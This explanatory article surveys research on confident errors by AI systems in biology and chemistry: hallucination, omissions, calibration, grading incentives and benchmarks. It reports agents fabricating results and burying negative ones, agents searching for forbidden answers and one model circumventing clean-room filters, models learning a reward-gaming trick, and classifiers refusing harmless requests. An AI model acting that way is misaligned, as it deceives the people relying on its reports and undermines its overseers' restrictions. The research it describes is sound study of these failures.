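# Confident but incorrect scientific claims by AI systems in biology and chemistry, and the safeguards against error and misuse

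## Research agents, confident errors and the cost of error in biology and chemistry

Scientists, doctors and members of the public now ask artificial intelligence (AI) systems questions about biology and chemistry, and some laboratories give these systems whole pieces of research to carry out. Most of the systems rest on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Many of their answers are right, but the wrong ones usually read no differently. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) note in *A practical risk framework for large language model use* that a made-up citation reads as fluently as a real one. A *confident error* is a false or unsupported claim stated without the doubt that the evidence calls for. In many settings such an error only wastes time, but in biology and chemistry it can injure a person or send a drug programme in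 the wrong direction. A correct answer can also do damage if the person asking intends harm, so developers restrict their models' answers on some topics.

### From question to report

A *research agent* is a language model connected to tools such as literature search, code or laboratory instruments, which carries out several research steps on its own. Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, places AI systems on a range. Chatbots respond to a single prompt. Other models consult documents before answering, or call a calculator, a database or a code interpreter. Agents pursue a goal over many rounds of action and result, and revise their plan as they go. Closed-loop systems, at the far end, can send instructions to laboratory robots and use the measurements to choose the next experiment. In many designs the model only produces text,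 including commands, and surrounding software called a harness executes the commands and returns the results to the model. The agent's *trace* is the recorded sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and results.

Suppose a plant biologist asks a research agent which genes respond when a tomato plant runs short of water. The agent splits the question into tasks, searches for papers, downloads a public dataset of gene activity, writes code to compare dry plants with watered ones, interprets the output and drafts a report. *Artificial Intelligence agents for biological research* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 115 studies, describes much the same workflow, with sub-agents for the separate tasks and an evaluation step that checks results along the way. The most interesting sentences in the report will be *synthesis statements*, which interpret data and literature together and go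 beyond what either shows alone, so no single source can confirm them.

A claim can go wrong at any of these steps, and an early error carries into later ones. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, tested eight combinations of model and harness on 100 tasks from seven scientific fields. They searched the 800 resulting traces, which averaged 92 steps, for failures at six stages of the work.

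| Stage | What the agent does | A frequent failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Turns the question into a hypothesis and a test | The experiment does not test the hypothesis | 52.5% |
| Literature search | Finds and combines papers | The search is too thin | 54.9% |
| Execution | Writes and runs code | The code differs from the method in the report | 72.1% |
| Analysis | Interprets the results | The method does not support the conclusion | 77.5% |
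| Writing | Drafts the report | The report overclaims and buries negative results | 78.1% |
| Self-review | Checks the draft | The review names a critical flaw and the conclusion stays as it was | 82.5% |

These percentages are approximate because another AI agent assigned the labels. On 50 runs that human experts had also labelled, its agreement with them was good but imperfect (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The tasks also excluded purely wet-lab studies, which are done at a bench with living cells or chemicals. Still, crashes and other engineering faults made up only 7.9% of failures, so a smooth finish and a tidy report are weak evidence that a run's conclusions are correct.

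### Four faults

Take a harmless question: how can cut lilies last longer in a vase?

One answer cites a trial, which nobody ever ran, in which a copper coin in the water doubled the life of the flowers. This is an *invented fact*, the result of what is usually called *hallucination*, fluent output with no basis in fact or in the sources given. In microbial genomics, language models invent gene names, software tools and mechanisms of drug resistance, according to *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics*. Invented references also appear in published papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. It found that one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a study that does not exist, compared with one in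 2,828 in 2023. The audit counts false references whatever their origin, but the timing of the increase points to language models.

Another answer cites a real trial but misreports it. The flowers lasted twelve days in a cold store, and the answer gives twelve days as the figure for a warm kitchen. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes this kind of failure, where the source does not support the claim, from citing a source that does not exist. Misread sources may well be the more common problem in agents' work. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 agent-written papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's own files, but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. This makes automated checking harder,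 because a test of whether a number appears somewhere in the files let through 87–95% of the misattributed ones. The sample is small and comes from a single benchmark, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere.

Even a careful check of every number can miss a *conclusion stronger than its data*. For example, an AI system might conclude that sugar extends the life of cut flowers because flowers in six vases in one kitchen lasted longer with sugar in the water. *DeepFact* (2026), a study of errors in AI research reports, lists several errors of this kind, including treating a correlation as a cause, generalizing from one small study, and announcing a 50% gain where the starting rate was 0.2%. Another, specific to biology, is applying a finding from one organism to a different one.

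The last answer gives accurate advice about clean water and trimmed stems but leaves out that lilies are poisonous to cats. An *omission* is a missing fact or warning that makes an otherwise accurate answer misleading or unsafe. Omissions are hard to catch because the reader has no wrong sentence to check and would have to know already what is missing. The best measurements come from medicine. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had specialists rate thousands of possible actions in cases that doctors had referred to them, then compared AI advice with those ratings. Depending on the system, the advice carried potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. *IatroBench* (2026) scored harm from omissions and harm from wrong advice separately in six models. Average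 harm from omissions ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 on its scale, while harm from wrong advice stayed below 0.5 in four of the six models. A Claude Opus model did the scoring, and Opus also had the lowest omission score, so the ranking of the models is less reliable than the gap between the two kinds of harm.

As models improve, fabrication makes up less of what goes wrong, so checks for it will catch a smaller share of errors. In the runs that Fei and colleagues examined, two Claude models each made up results in 3 of 100 runs, and the worst performer did so in 36 of 100. But claims that the agent's own work did not support were nearly as common in the strongest systems as in the weakest. Search tools also make a model less likely to invent a paper, but Sharpton and colleagues observe that it can still misread one it retrieves.

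### Calibration and abstention

A wrong answer does less damage if it is marked as uncertain. *Stated confidence* is the probability, or the strength of wording, that a model attaches to its own answer, and *calibration* is the match between that confidence and accuracy. Of a hundred answers given at 80% confidence, a well-calibrated model gets about eighty right. If only fifty-five are right, the model is overconfident. Good calibration can help readers decide which answers to check first, but it does not make a model accurate. A model that attached 50% confidence to every yes-or-no answer and was right half the time would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Earlier work reviewed in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) found that larger models are not necessarily better calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question.

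*Abstention* means declining to answer because the evidence or the model's knowledge is insufficient. The same review describes models that decline questions they could have answered but respond confidently to questions that have no answer. A single accuracy figure doesn't show these failures, because a system can raise its accuracy by answering only the easiest questions. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) therefore sets bounds on both how often the model answers and how often it is right when it does. Abstention differs from *refusal*, in which a model declines because the answer could help someone cause harm.

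### Why errors cost more in biology and chemistry

Testing a doubtful claim in biology is expensive and may require growing cells for weeks or following patients for years, whereas a programmer can often test doubtful code in seconds. *Streamline automated biomedical discoveries with agentic bioinformatics* gives the example of protein design, where a wrong prediction about a protein's structure or binding can lead to expensive failures in the lab. The people who gain most from an agent's help are often poorly equipped to check it. Sharpton and colleagues point out that many life scientists have no formal training in programming or statistics. They add that hallucination appears to be more frequent on obscure subjects, and much of biology concerns organisms and methods about which little has been written.

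In chemistry, even a very small error may cause irreversible harm. The words ethanol and methanol differ by one letter, and ethanol has only one more carbon atom than methanol, but ethanol is the alcohol in wine, while methanol can blind or kill. An error that small is easy to miss in a sentence, and a reader may act on it, as did a man who poisoned himself with sodium bromide after consulting a chatbot and substituting it for table salt.

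Errors can also reach patients through medical guidelines, which rest on reviews that combine the results of many studies. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* warns that when a review includes a fabricated or later-retracted study, its misleading result can pass into clinical recommendations and then into patient care. A false citation may do the same even when no false study is involved. Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) write in *Citation integrity in the AI era* that false citations may distort risk estimates and eligibility criteria, among other things. A doctor who follows the resulting guideline has little reason to suspect that a language model was involved.

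### An idea to test, or a piece of evidence

Thomas Burger, a computational biologist at Grenoble Alpes University, argues in the journal *Patterns* that if some errors will always slip through, much depends on what people do with AI output. His opinion article, *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology* (Burger, 2026), is about AI models that generate data resembling those collected in omics, the branch of biology that measures thousands of genes, proteins or other molecules at once. Fitting a model to data means finding one curve that runs close to many points. When a model generates data, there are few constraints, and many different curves pass through the same points. That freedom makes the output varied and useful, but it also lets in details that no real cell would show. Burger sees no clear boundary between useful variety and these false details, and doubts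 that every expert could tell a slightly hallucinated molecular profile from one that is merely odd.

In some uses, the model's output is only an idea to test. A model might sort through a huge number of candidate proteins and pick a few hundred for the laboratory. If it picks badly, the experiments fail and the team loses time and money, which Burger considers hardly worse than following a weak student's mistaken hunch. The model may also reject a good candidate, which is harder to notice because nobody tests the rejected proteins. But neither mistake leads to a false discovery, because researchers still test the model's picks before drawing a conclusion.

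That protection disappears when generated data take the place of measurements. A hallucination then becomes part of the evidence, and later analysis treats it as an observation. In an interview with Öz (2026), in *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*, Burger said that the usual problem is a hallucination corrupting real data somewhere in a long chain of processing. The error therefore need not look like a separate, suspicious finding. In spatial transcriptomics, for example, which maps gene activity across a slice of tissue, the measurements are sparse and researchers use AI models to fill the gaps. *From descriptive to generative* cautions that the filled-in signals can drift away from the biology and need *validation*, meaning a test against evidence independent of the process that produced them, before anyone interprets them as discoveries.

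Burger does not rule out all generated data. He proposes assuming that a hallucination has gone undetected and asking whether it could lead to a false discovery. He thinks generated data can pass this test when used for a *null model*, a simulation of what chance alone would produce, which researchers use to judge whether a result is special. If hallucinations make the simulated results more varied, a real effect has to be larger to stand out. Researchers then miss some real effects, but they do not mistake more chance results for real ones (*false positives*). This argument holds only if the errors do not reduce variation. A generator that stayed too close to the average would produce a null model with too little spread, making ordinary samples look remarkable. Burger addresses this by assuming that the data have no obvious bias, but that is a strong assumption for a tool whose errors are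 hard to see.

The article concerns generated data more than chatbots, but its distinction between ideas and evidence applies equally to an agent's written report. If a laboratory reads "This gene may help tomato plants survive drought" and plans an experiment, the sentence serves as an idea, but the same wording serves as evidence in a review article or a file for a regulator.

### False answers and dangerous true ones

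The discussion so far has covered the risk that honest users receive false answers, but there is also a risk that malicious users receive correct ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers these risks separately, placing biological and chemical weapons under malicious use and misleading medical advice under malfunctions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from the AI company Google DeepMind, also separates misuse from mistakes.

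Error and misuse call for different safeguards. To reduce false answers, developers can give a model access to reliable documents or train it to be more factual, and users can have experts check the result. The *International AI Safety Report* concludes that such measures lower failure rates, but that no combination of them yet gives the reliability that critical fields require. These measures do not stop a malicious user, who benefits from a more accurate model. Safeguards against misuse have to limit what a person can obtain. A *classifier*, a small AI system, flags requests or answers that belong to a restricted category. The model may then refuse, or the developer may use a *fallback* and pass the request to a less capable model. *Vetted access* gives a less restricted model only to organisations that have passed checks and accepted conditions. Some barriers, such as the screening of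 orders for synthetic DNA, lie outside the AI system.

Much of the knowledge involved is *dual-use*, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a test in which one model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments, a skill that vaccine researchers also need. It is uncertain how much this skill raises the real-world danger, because anyone trying to build a weapon must still obtain materials and equipment and carry out difficult procedures.

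The two sets of safeguards can also interfere with each other. A classifier may flag harmless requests as dangerous, so a student who asks how to store a solvent safely may get no answer. A model that withholds details out of caution may also withhold warnings. *IatroBench* partly supports this concern. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, one of the two models it had ranked as most safety-trained, scored only 0.09 for harm from wrong advice but 1.13 for harm from omission. Llama 4 Maverick, which was not one of those two, had the worst omission score, so caution cannot be the only reason that models omit warnings.

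## Theory of why models answer wrongly with confidence

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, gives the best-known explanation. It traces errors to the two stages of building a language model. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge body of text, and some errors follow from the statistics of rare facts. In post-training, developers adjust the model to make it more useful, and tests that mark answers only as right or wrong favour a guess over an admission of ignorance.

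### Rare facts

Kalai and colleagues compare two tasks, writing true sentences and judging whether sentences are true. A model that assigns a probability to every sentence can do both, because it can be used as a judge by counting a sentence as true if its probability is above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least about twice the error rate of this judge on an even mix of true and false sentences. So where true and false sentences look alike, the model will write false ones, even if its training text contained no mistakes.

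Birthdays are the main example. No pattern links a name to a date, so a model can know a birthday only if it appeared in the training text. An idea of Alan Turing's gives an estimate of how many birthdays the model has missed. Suppose a naturalist nets 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species that turned up only once. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then roughly 20%. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should likewise get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts correction terms from this figure. The main one is about 12 percentage points for a million training examples but only half a point for a billion, so the result is useful only for very large datasets.

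Obscure facts in biology are less arbitrary than birthdays, since a bacterium's relatives offer clues to its traits. The prediction still seems to hold roughly in medicine. The review *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reports that models hallucinate more on rare conditions with little training text.

None of this means a finished product must give false answers. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial program that never hallucinates because it only looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums, and otherwise replies "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, therefore rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a more pessimistic proof that no language model can match the correct answer on every possible input. But abstaining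 also counts as a failure to match, even though it misleads nobody.

A test in microbiology supports the more hopeful view. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models the names of 200 microbes that do not exist and told them they could answer "NA". The models claimed some knowledge of the invented species in 33.6% of answers, with rates ranging from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano, a small model, to 92% for the worst model. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that small models could match leading ones on calibration, so the ability to recognize when to abstain seems partly separate from how much a model knows.

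### Right-or-wrong grading

If models can learn to abstain, why do so many guess? Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a chance p of being right earns p points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so guessing pays whenever p is above 0. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. The average score for a guess is then

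p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). A model with a 60% chance of being right can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from a guess, so it should abstain.

| Chance of being right | Average score for a guess, no penalty | Average score for a guess, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
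| 10% | 0.1 | −2.6 |
| 60% | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument published in *Nature* in 2026, examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave essentially no credit for admitting ignorance. It also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. On accuracy, o4-mini scored higher, with 20.6% against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini, which usually abstained, answered only 20.8% incorrectly. Deducting even one point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

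As a simple safeguard, four leading models then answered each question twice and abstained if their answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell, in GPT-5's case from 49% to 42%. When the questions stated the penalty for wrong answers, a version of the same safeguard raised every model's score. Accuracy scores can therefore make a useful safeguard look harmful. The experiment did not test whether developers have rejected safeguards for this reason. OpenAI did release GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on this test than the earlier o4-mini.

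### Reward training and confidence

Grading has a more direct effect when developers use it in training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning causes overconfidence and supervised fine-tuning does not.

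Suppose that in a set of similar-looking laboratory cultures, 70% are bacteria and 30% are fungi. A model trained to imitate the records of these cultures will give "bacteria" a probability of about 70%, because any other figure fits the records worse. If training instead gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, "bacteria" averages 0.7 points and "fungi" 0.3, so the best strategy is to answer "bacteria" every time. Each round of training shifts more probability to "bacteria" until it approaches 100%, even though that answer is still wrong for 30% of the cultures.

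Xie and colleagues tested how training methods affect overconfidence by training copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the same data. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy started at 16.3 percentage points. Imitation training cut it to 3.4 points. A common reward method called GRPO left it at 13.5, and DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, left it at 11.7. The reward methods did not widen the gap, which Xie and colleagues explain by noting that the original model had already gone through reward training. They attribute the small improvement to higher accuracy. That is plausible, but it means the experiment is better evidence that imitation training reduces overconfidence than that reward training causes it. The experiment also measured the model's internal probabilities, which may not match how confident its wording sounds. *Balancing Classification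 and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found a similar trade-off. GRPO made models about 3% more accurate than imitation training did, but their confidence stayed close to 100%.

An experiment with biological data suggests that overconfidence comes from particular rewards and training methods. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disturbing a given gene would have a strong effect on a cell. Their reward depended on the probability the model stated, and was highest on average when that probability was correct. GRPO produced a calibration gap of 29 points with this reward, while two other training methods, PPO and RLOO, produced gaps of 4 points or less. PPO is one of the methods that Xie and colleagues blame for overconfidence. GRPO divides rewards by their spread within a group of answers, which weakened the penalty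 for overconfidence. When Bereket and Leskovec removed that step, the gap fell to 3.6 points.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the grading argument directly, because it changed the reward and kept the starting model and data the same. On unfamiliar tasks, the model's stated confidence was off by 40 points before training and 46 points after training with a right-or-wrong reward. Adding a deduction equal to the squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) reduced the gap to 21 points, with slightly higher accuracy. Rewards clearly matter, but the 40-point gap before any reward training must have another source.

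The deduction alone would be a bad reward. A model could give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and lose nothing, while an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success would lose 0.24 points on average. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models sometimes learn this trick. Adding a point for correctness raises the honest attempt's average score to 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, while the trick still scores 0. Tan and colleagues also proved that averaging the t/(1 − t) grading rule over all thresholds gives rewards that discourage the trick. Weighting each threshold by 2(1 − t) gives exactly the combined reward that Damani and colleagues used.

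When confidence is measured also matters. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in mathematics tests, a reward-trained model's confidence before it began reasoning was worse than chance at telling easy problems from hard ones. Its confidence over the completed reasoning was much more useful. A vote among the most confident tenth of its attempts was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a vote among all of them.

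Some rewards come from human ratings instead of an answer key. The survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Sharpton and colleagues add that training on human feedback inclines models to agree with the user, so a scientist who asks for criticism of a favourite hypothesis may get support for it instead. Better benchmark scoring would not remove either pressure.

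### How errors accumulate in agents

A research agent takes many steps, so even rare errors add up. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all succeed is 0.98^20, or about 67%. At 99% per step it is 82%, and at 95% only 36%. The agents that Fei and colleagues studied averaged 92 steps, and at 98% per step only about 16% of runs that long would be free of error. Not every error makes the conclusion wrong, since a failed search may do no harm if the agent searches again.

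In practice, errors at different steps are rarely independent. Suppose an agent misreads the question in one run out of ten and then gets each step right only 80% of the time, but makes no errors in the other nine runs. Its average reliability is still 98% per step, but about 90% of its 20-step runs are free of error. With 98% reliability over 20 steps, the share of error-free runs can be anywhere from 60%, if no run has more than one error, to 98%, if every run with an error is wrong at all 20 steps. Errors with a common cause leave more runs error-free, but they make the bad runs harder to spot, because several wrong results may support each other. They also weaken the answer-twice safeguard, since two answers from the same model can rest on the same false belief.

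Later checks can raise the chance of an error-free run. In the independent case, a check that repairs half of the errors raises it from 67% to 82%, and one that repairs nine in ten raises it to 96%. But a check that repairs half of the errors and also spoils just 1% of the correct steps leaves it at 67%. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) cites a growing body of research showing that models have limited ability to correct themselves without outside feedback. Rerunning the code or repeating a measurement provides such feedback, but asking the same model to reread its draft does not. Even when a model finds a flaw, it may not fix it, as the self-reviews in Fei and colleagues' runs showed.

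### What the theory leaves out

The theory works best for questions with a single short answer. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 framework on which the rare-fact argument builds defines a fact as whatever the source documents contain. Under that definition, a correct new hypothesis would count as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by dividing statements into valid and false ones, but they still grade every answer as right, wrong or an abstention. This grading is poorly suited to a synthesis statement in a research report, which may be partly right, or true but unsupported by the data.

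Invented references are also hard to explain as errors about rare facts. Websites, CVs and other papers mention most publications many times, so few of them should count as rare, yet models often make references up. The *Nature* paper acknowledges this and suggests that neural networks are less reliable than databases at storing titles. That may be true, but it is a different explanation.

In a rival account of overconfidence, *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue that a model's stated confidence is just more generated text, which reflects how people express confidence and not how often they are right. This could explain why the model that Damani and colleagues started with was so badly calibrated. But that team's training roughly halved the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the problem is at least partly curable.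 Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild also work for a company that promotes an alternative to language models.

The theory does not cover omissions. The answer about cut lilies that left out the danger to cats contained no false sentence, so it would get full marks. Penalties for errors could make omissions more common, because a model can avoid a wrong sentence by leaving it out. Kalai and colleagues count leaving out details as one way to signal uncertainty, but the reader gets no signal from a missing warning. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* notes that models trained to say "I don't know" may also start to withhold things they do know.

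The theory also does not account well for agents that ignore evidence. An agent whose own results contradict its conclusion already has the fact it needs, so the fact's rarity cannot be the cause. A reward for finished, positive-sounding reports might produce this behaviour, but none of these experiments tested that.

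## Question tests of confidence, completeness and laboratory safety

The theory explains why models sound more confident than they should, but not by how much. Researchers measure this by asking a model questions with known answers, having it state its confidence in each answer, and comparing that confidence with its accuracy. The theory does not cover omissions, but these tests can also catch those, such as a missing warning, if the answer key lists what a good answer should contain. Finding out whether readers believe a confident answer requires trials with people.

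### Scoring confidence

Suppose three models answer the same ten questions about which liquids mix with water, and each gets seven right. Model A states 90% confidence every time. Model B states 90% for its seven right answers and 30% for its three wrong ones. Model C states 70% every time.

The simplest measure is the *calibration gap*, which is average confidence minus accuracy. Model A's gap is 90 − 70 = 20 percentage points, so it is overconfident. But a gap near zero can mislead, because overconfidence on some questions may cancel out underconfidence on others. *Expected calibration error* prevents this. To calculate it, evaluators sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, take the absolute gap in each group, and average these gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

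The *Brier score* looks at each answer separately:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Damani and colleagues deducted this squared difference in their training experiment. Model A scores 0.1² = 0.01 on each right answer and 0.9² = 0.81 on each wrong one, so its average is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81)/10 = 0.25.

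| Model | Stated confidence | Calibration gap | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% every time | 20 points | 20 points | 0.25 |
| B | 90% when right, 30% when wrong | 2 points | 16 points | 0.034 |
| C | 70% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |

Model C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which three answers are wrong. A reader could find all three of Model B's wrong answers from its confidence, even though its expected calibration error is nearly as large as Model A's. Model B has by far the best Brier score because the score improves when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as well as when it matches accuracy. Models A and C are equally accurate, but Model A's score is worse because it overstates its confidence.

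A model that guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Lower scores are better, so any model that scores above 0.1875 on four-option questions is doing worse than random guessing with 25% stated confidence.

### Overconfidence on hard questions

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. This gap depends heavily on the mix of questions. Nearly all the models were underconfident on science trivia and reading passages, but they were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school entrance test, where accuracy averaged only 58.6%.

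Those sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the team devised a task in which only the difficulty changes. The model predicts the age at which a person of a given sex and current age will die, and states its confidence that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability. For a margin of 20 years, the models' average stated confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. For a margin of one year, the figures were 34.2% and 9.6%. Confidence fell as the task got harder, but by much less than the real probability did.

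People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. A common explanation is that confidence reflects accuracy only roughly and changes less than accuracy does as difficulty changes. The effect was weaker in the five models marketed as reasoning models. Their stated confidence correlated at 0.94 with the real probability, compared with 0.48 for the other six. Still, the good result on science trivia gives laboratories little reassurance, since research questions tend to be hard.

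A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, stated about the same confidence on harder questions as on easier ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models from six companies 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. On an easier quiz about reading charts, it also stated about 98% confidence but was right 97% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better calibrated. When it stated 90% or more, its confidence averaged 94.5% and its accuracy was 94.8%, although it became mildly overconfident, by about five points, once the folder also contained irrelevant documents.

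The 16-point gap for GPT-5.6-sol may be overstated. Sánchez warns that the automatic grader marked some right answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". With the full folder, the six models stated at least 80% confidence in 72% of their wrong answers. A provisional rescoring cut that share to about 50%. Confident errors remained common under every scoring Sánchez tried, but the test is too small and too far from biology to reliably estimate how often they occur in that field.

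The six models also tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.43 with the original grader and 0.21 after the rescoring. Agreement between two companies' models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

### Accuracy and calibration come apart

Higher accuracy does not always come with better confidence estimates. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models three times each on 200 unpublished four-option questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, at 82.7%, but ranked second on the Brier score, effectively tied with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was 76.0% accurate. Both Brier scores round to 0.103, and the difference between them was smaller than each model's variation between runs.

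Lower in the ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each right about 69% of the time, but Claude's Brier score was 0.145, while Gemini's was 0.213, which is worse than honest guessing. Five of the 15 models failed to beat honest guessing. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models, with a score of 0.367. Nearly all of its stated confidence levels were either close to 25% or above 80%, and they had little relation to whether its answers were right.

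ffrench-Constant and colleagues also had one volunteer take the test, with internet access and a minute per question. The volunteer was right only 70.5% of the time, less often than eight of the models, but had the lowest expected calibration error of all and a Brier score of 0.105. One person is hardly a sample. The questions were also deliberately odd, and none dealt with biology or chemistry. One asked for the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a particular day.

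A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer is presented as its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six freely downloadable models the same answers twice, once as the model's own reply and once as part of the user's message. The models gave answers presented as their own 16 to 27 points more confidence on average, depending on how the researchers asked for it. This is surprising because models tend to agree with their users. The result suggests a simple precaution: a scientist can paste a model's answer into a new message as the scientist's own and ask how likely it is to be right. In the experiments this reduced overconfidence without any retraining, though the models were small by current standards.

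The best-known evidence from chemistry is ChemBench, which Mirza, Alampara and colleagues published in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025. It compared language models with human chemists using a collection of more than 2,700 questions. The best models outscored the best chemists on average, but they struggled with some basic tasks and were overconfident. On questions about chemical safety, their stated confidence was only weakly related to whether their answers were correct. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is a reason to test current models on safety questions but does not show how they would score.

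### Incomplete conclusions

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called SciConBench to check paragraph-length answers for false statements and important omissions. Its questions come from Cochrane reviews, in which experts gather the studies on a medical question, judge their quality and write a conclusion. The version used in the paper contained 9,107 questions with expert-written conclusions. The main scores come from 268 of these, taken from reviews that appeared after the models' training data ended.

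To score an answer, a language model first splits it into single facts and checks each against the review. *Factual precision* is the share of facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicts. *Factual recall* is the share of facts in the experts' conclusion that the answer covers. Suppose an answer contains ten facts, of which the review supports six, contradicts one and does not mention three. Its precision is 0.6 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.54. If it covers three of the eight facts in the experts' conclusion, its recall is 0.375. The *F1 score* combines the two in a way that punishes a low value of either:

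F1 = 2 × 0.54 × 0.375/(0.54 + 0.375) = 0.44

An agent with web access could find the review and copy its conclusion. Agents searched for it even when their instructions forbade this. The team therefore built a "clean room", a set of filters that remove Cochrane pages and search results that appeared after the review. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still got around the filters by using a memorized identifier to fetch a review from a database, and the team then blocked that route. With the filters on, every system's F1 score fell by 0.020 to 0.172.

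| System | Access to the review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | Open | 0.628 | 0.483 | 0.508 |
| o3-deep-research | Blocked | 0.441 | 0.342 | 0.337 |
| OpenEvidence | Open | 0.580 | 0.541 | 0.522 |
| Google AI Overview | Open | 0.508 | 0.367 | 0.384 |
| Google AI Mode | Open | 0.443 | 0.380 | 0.361 |

OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored 0.337, the best clean-room result among the eight systems in the main comparison. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.1-sol, has since reached 0.411, but no model has passed 0.49 on precision, recall or F1 in the clean room. The SciConBench website now tests the latest models from seven laboratories every month, on a fixed set of questions and on newly published reviews.

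Search barely improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's score and lowered the scores of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 from memory alone and 0.300 when it could search in the clean room. The comparison may have favored memory, because Cochrane updates its old reviews and most conclusions stay the same, so the models could have learned them from earlier versions. Even so, giving a model a search tool does not ensure that it can combine what it finds.

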